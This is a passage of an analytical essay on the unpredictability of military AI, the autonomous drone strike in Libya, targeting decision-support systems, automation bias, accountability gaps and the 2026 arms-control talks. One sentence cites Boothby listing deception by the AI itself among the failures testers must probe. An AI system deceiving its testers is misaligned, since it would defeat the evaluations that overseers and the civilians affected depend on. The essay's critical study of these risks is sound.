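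Wood would rather have handlers who train with one system until they know how it behaves, as soldiers do with combat dogs. Wood can distinguish six kinds of sniffing in the family dog but doubts that a written description would let a stranger do the same. In 1988, the crew of the cruiser USS Vincennes mistook an Iranian airliner for a fighter and killed all 290 people on board. Wood blames overconfidence in the ship's combat system, a poor interface and bad communication, none of which an explanation of the software would have fixed.

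This is good advice about training, but familiarity helps least with the failures that worry Holland Michel. A handler learns how a system behaves in the conditions in which they have used it. The taped speed sign worked because it was unusual, and a driver who knew the car well might have been as surprised as anyone else.

Wood also objects to the tunnel example, arguing that nobody can say exactly what human soldiers will do in an unexplored tunnel either, so the useful question is what the drone will do given a particular input. That is a fair reply on operational predictability, but it is less effective against the argument about data, because people would still have to know how the system responds to inputs they never thought to try. Wood accepts that training cannot cover every scenario and that such systems will nearly always be able to surprise their users.

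Holland Michel and Wood are closer than the words "explainable" and "understandable" suggest. Holland Michel's definition already includes the user's knowledge, which Wood's handlers are meant to acquire. Marijan adds that some technical explanation is worth keeping even if soldiers never read it, because investigators of a possible war crime need to establish whether the machine malfunctioned or a person made the wrong choice.

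### Whether test results can stand in for an explanation

William Boothby, a former deputy director of the Royal Air Force's legal services, writes in the Lieber Institute's *AI, the Box, and the Black* (2026) that a system might give the right answers in testing for the wrong reasons, then apply the same logic in war with disastrous results. He expects states to treat trust as a matter of degree and to specify how much each use requires, with perhaps ten out of ten for a decision about nuclear weapons. Holland Michel had expressed a similar view in his work in 2020.

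But Boothby also says that testers must have a complete list of the factors that can make a system perform badly, including bias, enemy hacking and deception by the AI itself, and must test for all of them. If Holland Michel is right, nobody can write that list, and test results can replace an explanation only where the conditions of use stay close to those of the tests. That is easier to guarantee for a missile-defence system at sea than for a drone searching a city.

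People also make mistakes, but Boothby argues that others can usually identify a human error and learn from it, while investigators may not find out what went wrong inside an AI system in time, or at all. Wood observes that people cannot always say why they acted, so the contrast is probably too sharp. It is still a reason to require more of an AI system than matching a person's error rate.

### Evidence from self-driving cars

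Armies rarely publish their failures, so the best public evidence comes from elsewhere. Cummings (2026), in *What Self-driving Car Operations Can Teach Us about Incorporating AI into Weapons*, uses crash reports that US regulators require from companies running self-driving cars. She sorts crashes in California in 2023 into four types:

| Type of crash | Share | Did designers anticipate it, according to Cummings? |
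|---|---|---|
| Possible false detection: the car brakes for an obstacle that is not there, and another vehicle hits it from behind | 50% | No |
| Unexpected action by somebody else | 33% | No |
| Missed detection, such as a pole, a gate or a flooded road | 10% | Yes |
| Planning mistake after correct detection | 7% | Yes |

On these figures, 83% of the crashes were of types that designers had not anticipated, and the problems emerged only on real roads. This strongly supports Holland Michel's view of testing, though the 50% figure is probably too high. Cummings notes that about 30% of crashes between human drivers are also struck-from-behind collisions, so some of the self-driving cars would presumably have been hit without any false detection. The table also shows only how crashes divide into types, so it does not show that the cars crash more often than people do.

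One of her cases looks like a data issue in Holland Michel's sense. In October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and knocked her into the path of a car operated by the company Cruise. The Cruise car braked but struck her, and she fell underneath. It had no sensor for objects below it, so its data were incomplete. Its accelerometers had registered the collision, but the system did not use that information and moved the car to the kerb, dragging her about 20 feet (6 metres).

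Cummings concludes that governments should invest in physical test ranges, since developers who rely on simulation may never discover some failures. She also wants them to share what they learn, as airlines did with accident reports in the 1990s. Both would help. But the cars revealed their main problems in ordinary traffic, where hardly anybody was trying to fool them. A test range can reproduce known hazards and some accidental surprises, and it will always be a poor substitute for an enemy who studies the weapon. (Her separate case against generative AI in weapons is weaker, because it relies largely on tests of models from 2023 and 2024 that newer ones have far surpassed.)

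Her evidence also qualifies the word "unforeseeable". Engineers now know that phantom braking happens, though they cannot predict when and have no reliable cure. Real-world use reveals some previously unknown types of failure, but with weapons this may happen only after people have died.

### A difference in kind or in degree

When *Known Unknowns* came out, UNIDIR (2021) quoted Holland Michel as saying that all complex weapons fail, but that autonomous systems are unique because their failures are "wide, inevitable and unforeseeable". "Unique" is too strong. Failure is inevitable in any complex weapon, as he says, and ordinary software has always contained errors its makers did not know about. A 2016 UNIDIR paper, as summarised by UNIDIR (2021), was more careful, holding that every complex, hazardous technology carries unintended risks and that autonomous weapons "may" add new ones.

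A system that recognises objects depends on countless details of its surroundings, and with machine learning even its designers may not know which details matter. The colour of a wall or the wording on a label could change what it targets. A conventional shell can also fail in many ways, but such details will not change its target. IEET's *Predictability and Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems (LAWS)* similarly argues that predictability in engineering is always a matter of degree, but that traditional standards of reliability no longer suffice for machines with growing autonomy.

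Wood points out that many autonomous weapons have been in service for decades with little or no AI. Some missiles home in on radar emissions, and some ship defences judge a threat mainly by its speed and heading. False data can fool these too, but engineers can state the rule each weapon follows and work out many of the ways the weapon could fail. Holland Michel's argument applies most strongly to weapons that use machine learning to recognise targets in crowded, changing places.

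## Autonomous weapons, AI advice on targets and human judgement

Weapons that use machine learning to recognise people may already have been used in combat by 2020. That spring, forces of Libya's Government of National Accord attacked rival troops retreating from Tripoli. A UN panel of experts reported the next year that the weapons used included the Kargu-2, a small quadcopter made by the Turkish company STM. The Lieber Institute's *The Kargu-2 Autonomous Attack Drone* describes it as an anti-personnel weapon that can operate autonomously or under manual control. The panel called such drones "lethal autonomous weapons systems" and wrote that their users had programmed them to attack "without requiring data connectivity between the operator and the munition" (quoted in WRVO, 2021).

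The panel listed the Kargu-2 alongside other uncrewed aircraft and loitering munitions, which circle until they find a target, so readers cannot tell which weapon hit whom. In *A.I. Drone May Have Acted on Its Own in Attacking Fighters*, a news report preserved by News Sniffer, Ulrike Franke of the European Council on Foreign Relations pointed out that the panel did not say how independently the drone had acted or how much oversight people had. It was also unclear whether anyone had died, according to Axios' *The age of killer robots may have already begun* (2021).

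### Why the definition matters less than it seems

Holland Michel wrote about the strike for Defense One (2021) in an article that UNIDIR republished as *Libya’s UAV Strike Should Galvanize Efforts to Do Something About Autonomous Weapons*. He thought it impossible to say whether the age of autonomous warfare had arrived. If the Kargu-2 could carry out every step of a strike and tell targets apart by features such as faces, as its maker claimed, most definitions of an autonomous weapon would cover it. If it could only lock on to an object in its camera's view and follow it, it was closer to a heat-seeking missile. He guessed it fell somewhere in between. Its operators had also programmed the mission, which he counted as a form of human control.

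According to the article's subtitle, the time had come to settle the "thorny definitional questions", but Holland Michel doubted that one definition could be broad enough to cover weapons like the Kargu-2 and still specific enough to mean anything. Enforcing it would also be hard, because an autonomous drone looks like any other from the ground, and even taking one apart may not show what it can do. Manufacturers exaggerate their products' intelligence, and armies may falsely claim that a person was in charge.

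Holland Michel wanted states to act without a perfect definition of autonomous weapons, because they would face many more borderline cases and arguing over how to classify each one would protect nobody. He thought they needed rules for borderline weapons, ways to certify the reliability of any weapon with autonomous features, and quick measures against misuse. This approach is more workable than waiting for a perfect definition, since an inspector can check how often a weapon hits the wrong target without first deciding whether it is autonomous.

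Holland Michel was less careful when he wrote that the drones would have failed "constantly" in such surroundings. Nobody had published a record of their failures, so he was inferring this from his general argument about unpredictable data. He also forecast that the first users of autonomous weapons would be those willing to try highly imperfect ones, rather than rich and cautious states. The experimental Russian drone that hit a wall in Zaporizhzhia fits that forecast.

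### Control before the final button

People who debate autonomous weapons often ask whether a human is "in the loop", meaning somebody approves each attack, or "on the loop", meaning somebody watches and can intervene. Many of them call for meaningful human control, a contested requirement that people keep real rather than merely formal control over the use of force. Final approval by a human does not guarantee such control, because people make many of the decisions that shape an attack much earlier.

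Holland Michel explored this problem in *Inside the messy ethics of making war with machines* (2023), an article for MIT Technology Review that an Argentine university site carries as *Dentro de la desordenada ética de hacer la guerra con las máquinas*. He imagines a chatbot alerting a commander that satellites have spotted a truck entering a city block that the army considers a possible rocket launch site. The chatbot has already told the best-placed artillery unit to take aim. It reports no civilian buildings nearby, but adds that nobody has checked. A drone shows the truck backing into a narrow passage. The truck might be carrying warheads or taking water to a home, and the commander has a moment to press a button marked "Approve fire order".

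By then, somebody has put that block on a list, engineers have chosen the examples used to train the software, and officers have let the system alert the guns before anyone has checked the buildings. The commander controls only the decisions that remain. *From Reliability to Fit*, a US Army War College article, similarly argues that thinking in a combat unit is spread across people, tools and surroundings, and that AI changes how that thinking is divided as well as its speed.

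Former US Navy secretary Richard Danzig, whom Holland Michel quotes, pointed out that a president who orders a nuclear strike in response to incoming missiles will not have seen them. Algorithms in the air defence network will have detected and identified them, and "the most that can be said" is that a human being is involved.

If control is spread out, responsibility should be too. Carol Smith, a researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, told Holland Michel that everyone involved should share it. But each of them could then blame somebody else, or they could all blame the person who pressed the button. The scholar M.C. Elish calls that person a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. Sharing responsibility probably works only if an army decides beforehand who answers for what, including who answers for the list of suspect blocks.

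### From sensor to strike

The commander's chatbot is a decision-support system, a kind of software Holland Michel examined in his 2024 report for the ICRC. That May, in Just Security's *The Machine Got it Wrong?*, he set out the report's argument that people who act on an AI system's output need to know the uncertainties, assumptions and biases in it, and how these affect their decision.

Sensor data always leave something out. A satellite image can show a truck but not its cargo. Infrared sensors do not record colour, and satellite positioning is never exact to the millimetre, though an object's colour or exact position could determine whether it is civilian. The wide-area cameras used over Baltimore left out much more, showing each person as a single pixel. Training data also have gaps. If they included no children carrying sticks, the software might label a child with a stick as an adult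 with a gun, and the user would have no way of knowing why.

Software relies on assumptions to turn data into an assessment. In older systems, programmers write these assumptions as rules. One such rule might mark any object flying towards a base at more than 300 knots as a possible threat, although airliners sometimes do that too. A machine-learning system derives its assumptions from labelled examples, so there may be no written rule to check.

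These assumptions can fail badly when people's circumstances change. Holland Michel cites reports that software used in Gaza treats frequent changes of phone number as one sign that somebody is a fighter. But civilians there often change numbers because they have lost their phones or service in the fighting. In some countries road crews dig at night because it is cooler, which can make them look like insurgents planting bombs. A system that treats anyone with a gun as a threat will be biased against farmers who carry guns to guard livestock. Holland Michel thinks that no system can be free of bias, and that armies should therefore use each one only where its biases are least likely to matter.

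A high accuracy rate can conceal how often such errors reach the commander. Suppose, with invented numbers, that software looks for 1,000 fighters among 100,000 people and classifies 99.9% of both fighters and civilians correctly:

- It flags 999 of the 1,000 fighters.
- It also flags 0.1% of the 99,000 civilians, which is 99 people.
- Of the 1,098 people flagged, 99 are civilians, or 9%.

If there were only 100 fighters, about half the people flagged would be civilians. The software would be just as accurate, but a commander who had heard the "99.9%" figure would greatly underestimate the chance that a flagged person was a civilian.

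The way a system presents its recommendation can narrow the choice further. Fire Weaver, a product that the Israeli company Rafael has sold to Israel's army, finds an enemy position, picks the unit best placed to fire and puts a crosshair on the target in that unit's sights. In a company video, the user chooses between "Approve" and "Abort", with no button for watching the target for longer before deciding.

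Designers can build systems that leave room for human judgement. The Pentagon's research agency DARPA built a system called URSA, in which robots and drones scouted ahead of troops in cities. An ethics and law group advised DARPA to have the software label people only as "persons of interest", never as threats, and to drop a plan for it to infer people's intentions. DARPA did both. The group also talked DARPA out of a wrist-worn version, because a soldier under fire has no time to question a screen. Palantir, which makes military software, told Holland Michel that it deliberately builds in delays, for instance by requiring a second source of intelligence, but its demonstration video did not appear to include that check.

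### Too much trust, too little time

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without adequate checking. Heidy Khlaaf, the chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, told Democracy Now! in August 2026 that people are prone to accept an algorithm's recommendations without corroborating the evidence. The issue had become pressing by then. PBS's *The Hidden Dangers of AI in Modern Warfare* (2026) describes reports that the United States was using AI in its war with Iran while the Pentagon pushed for less human oversight.

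Faster targeting makes checking harder. According to the MIT Technology Review article, the US Army said it cut a targeting cycle from 20 minutes to 20 seconds in live tests. Ukraine's GIS Arta, which matches Russian targets with artillery units, reportedly cut a similar process from 20 minutes to one. Gregory Allen, an architect of the Pentagon's AI policies, calls GIS Arta "just traditional software", so the time pressure does not come from AI alone.

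Neither figure measures how long anyone had to think. If software saves 15 minutes of passing messages, a commander could in principle use five of them to examine the truck more closely. But armies want these systems largely so they can fire sooner, and in a 20-second cycle a person has less than 20 seconds to think.

Distrusting a machine that is right can also kill people. In another of Holland Michel's scenarios, a soldier on a rooftop sees a red box appear in his gunsight around a figure in a window. He should hold fire if the figure is a child, but if it is a sniper, a moment's doubt could get his teammates killed. Holland Michel notes that pilots have crashed because they disregarded a machine that was right. Telling soldiers to be sceptical is therefore not enough, because they need some way of knowing when to doubt the machine.

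### Can a machine be wrong?

Holland Michel ends the Just Security article by asking people to "stop saying the machine got it wrong". He argues that a computer does what its code and algorithms determine unless somebody has hacked it or it has broken down, and that only people can obey or break the laws of war. If soldiers kill a child on a system's advice, he considers people at fault.

That is sound as a point of law, but "AI systems do not fail" is an odd claim from someone who had argued three years earlier that their failures were inevitable. Software that labels children as gunmen has failed by any ordinary engineering standard. Calling this a failure does not excuse anyone, and it may lead investigators to the people who designed, tested and bought the software.

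Holland Michel accepts that an operator cannot be fully blamed for assumptions that nobody disclosed. The designers may have legal protection, or the problem may never have shown up in testing, and the leaders who chose the system are unlikely to be court-martialled. The result is an "accountability gap", which extends the responsibility paradox in his UNIDIR work from weapons to AI advice.

Secrecy makes it harder to determine who is responsible when military AI fails. In 2018 the Pentagon exempted Project Maven, its programme for recognising targets in drone video, from freedom-of-information requests. In 2021 the secretary of the Air Force said that AI algorithms had been part of a "live operational kill chain", the sequence of steps leading to a strike. A spokesperson later told Holland Michel that they had not. If outsiders cannot establish whether the software was involved, they have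 little chance of finding out who should have caught its mistake.

### The case for machine advice

Supporters of military AI reply that critics compare it with idealised soldiers. Heller (2023) points to decades of psychological research showing that bias, negative emotion and physical limits distort people's decisions, especially in danger. Heller is defending autonomous weapons, but the argument applies at least as well to AI decision support, because a person can still overrule the advice.

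AI may also leave better evidence of how people made a decision. DKI APCSS's *Responsibility in Machine Age Warfare* (2026), from a US defence studies centre, argues that software can record what information people considered and which options they rejected, whereas a frightened officer's reasoning may leave no trace. This is an advantage if somebody independent can read the records. Even then, a log can show that an officer pressed "Approve" after four seconds, but not what the officer understood.

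The Red Cross accepts part of the case. An article on the military site Wavell Room reports its view that tools that gather and analyse information faster and more widely could help people make decisions that reduce the risk to civilians. For example, a tool could save people in a shelter by finding social media posts that reveal it before an attack. The article adds that users should check the output against several sources.

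Holland Michel wrote in 2023 that fewer civilian casualties were possible but "not yet demonstrated". The research on human weakness shows room for improvement, but it does not show that an army with AI harms fewer people. Greater accuracy per attack would not show this either, because AI could also increase the pace and scale of war, as the ICRC fears. If an army makes 100 attacks and 10% hit the wrong target, it makes 10 mistakes. If AI halves that rate but lets the army make 300 attacks, it makes 15. Supporters would need to show that total harm falls, which would require armies to publish far more than they do now.

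Holland Michel also has an objection that doesn't depend on the number of casualties. He suspects there may be something wrong in choosing when a person dies "the way you hail a ride from Uber". The anthropologist Lucy Suchman told him, more precisely, that knowing what fresh laundry on a balcony means, while wanting your teammates to live, is a judgement that cannot be reduced to numbers. This will not persuade readers who care only about how many people die, but it explains why he would still want a person to decide even if the software became very good.

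### Four assumptions behind AI policy

In *Recalibrating assumptions on AI*, his 2023 paper for Chatham House, Holland Michel turned from weapons to the beliefs that lead governments to want AI. He reviewed national strategies, draft laws and technical research, and drew on an expert round table.

| Assumption | His objection | Some of his evidence |
|---|---|---|
| AI is intelligent and can take on any human task | It imitates narrow parts of intelligence and may fail outside tests | Language models' unpredictable errors; slow progress on self-driving cars; disappointing medical and COVID-19 tools |
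| More data make better AI | Data must fit the task, and collecting them creates risks | Medical models can do worse at another hospital; surveillance firms used a public set of celebrity photographs |
| States are in a race | Speed can undermine safety and fairness | One ranking gives having an AI strategy the same weight as internet use; others rely on skills that LinkedIn users report themselves |
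| Engineers can build ethics into AI | Fairness and accountability also depend on institutions | Nobody can remove all bias or find every failure by testing; audits often lack force |

Much of the evidence in the first row is out of date because AI has improved. In 2023 Holland Michel said language models could perhaps write "a passable high school essay". In May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved a conjecture about distances between points that the mathematician Paul Erdős had posed 80 years earlier, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning...* (May 2026). Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (October 2026) reports that the company's diagnostic system was right on 83% of very hard medical cases, compared with 36% for doctors who had reference materials. Driverless taxis now carry paying passengers in several American cities.

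Holland Michel accepted that AI would someday succeed where it was struggling, but he also called it "inherently limited" in its capacity to replicate human intelligence and suggested that the boom might already be fading. Both judgements now look much too pessimistic. His warning that success in tests may not carry over to real use has held up better. The Microsoft cases were simulated, and battlefield conditions differ more from test conditions than hospital conditions do.

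The other three rows depend less on how capable AI is. A better model does not make a secretive ministry accountable or a ranking based on self-reported skills more reliable.

He recommends that policymakers label assumptions as assumptions, ask whose interests they serve and plan for the worst outcomes as well as the best. Before a government develops an AI system, it should assess the likely benefits and risks, whether the organisation using it can monitor it and answer for any harm it causes, and whether a method without AI would do the job more safely. Estimates of the benefits should not depend on breakthroughs that have not happened.

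That last rule is sensible for deciding whether to buy a targeting system this year, but it is a poor guide to long-term policy because governments would need to repeat the assessment as the technology changes. A health ministry that applied the rule to automated diagnosis in 2023 and never reassessed it would have been badly out of date by 2026.

The month after the paper appeared, Holland Michel complained in The Independent that the loudest voices on AI showed "a startling level of misplaced certainty" about what it could do and how people could control it. His own confidence about AI's limits also proved misplaced, but his complaint about control still has force.

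### The rules in late 2026

No treaty specifically on autonomous weapons is in force. The Group of Governmental Experts, the UN forum in Geneva, has a mandate under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons to formulate elements of a possible instrument by consensus, which lets any state block an agreement. The mandate leaves open whether the instrument would be binding. The group is due to report to the convention's review conference in November 2026. Holland Michel argued in the Chatham House paper that the talks had failed to produce binding rules partly because some states feared for their own technological development.

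The talks produced some non-binding guidance in May 2023, when the states agreed that an army will probably break the law with autonomous weapons unless it limits how long, how widely and on what scale it uses them. In doing so, they recognised that people can exercise control before launch. Holland Michel had hoped for faster progress. After the Libya strike, he wanted states to find answers within six months, before their review conference in December 2021.

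Any agreement on autonomous weapons could also miss decision-support systems, which now concern Holland Michel most. These systems leave the attack to a person, so they fall outside the usual definition of an autonomous weapon. SIPRI (2025), in a report that acknowledges Holland Michel's help, compares the risks and legal issues of both technologies and asks how decision support fits into international policy. A separate political declaration, which 52 states had endorsed by May 2024, covers military AI more broadly and calls for personnel who can make "context-informed judgments". Holland Michel thinks this understates how hard it will be to train them.

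Presidents Trump and Xi touched on the subject when they met in Shenzhen in November 2026. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI, according to Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI...* (November 2026), but no written statement from the talks included that agreement. China's account, according to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (December 2026), was that the two countries should keep AI "always under human control". Control is a stricter standard than involvement, because an officer with a few seconds to choose between "Approve" and "Abort" is involved but may have very little control.
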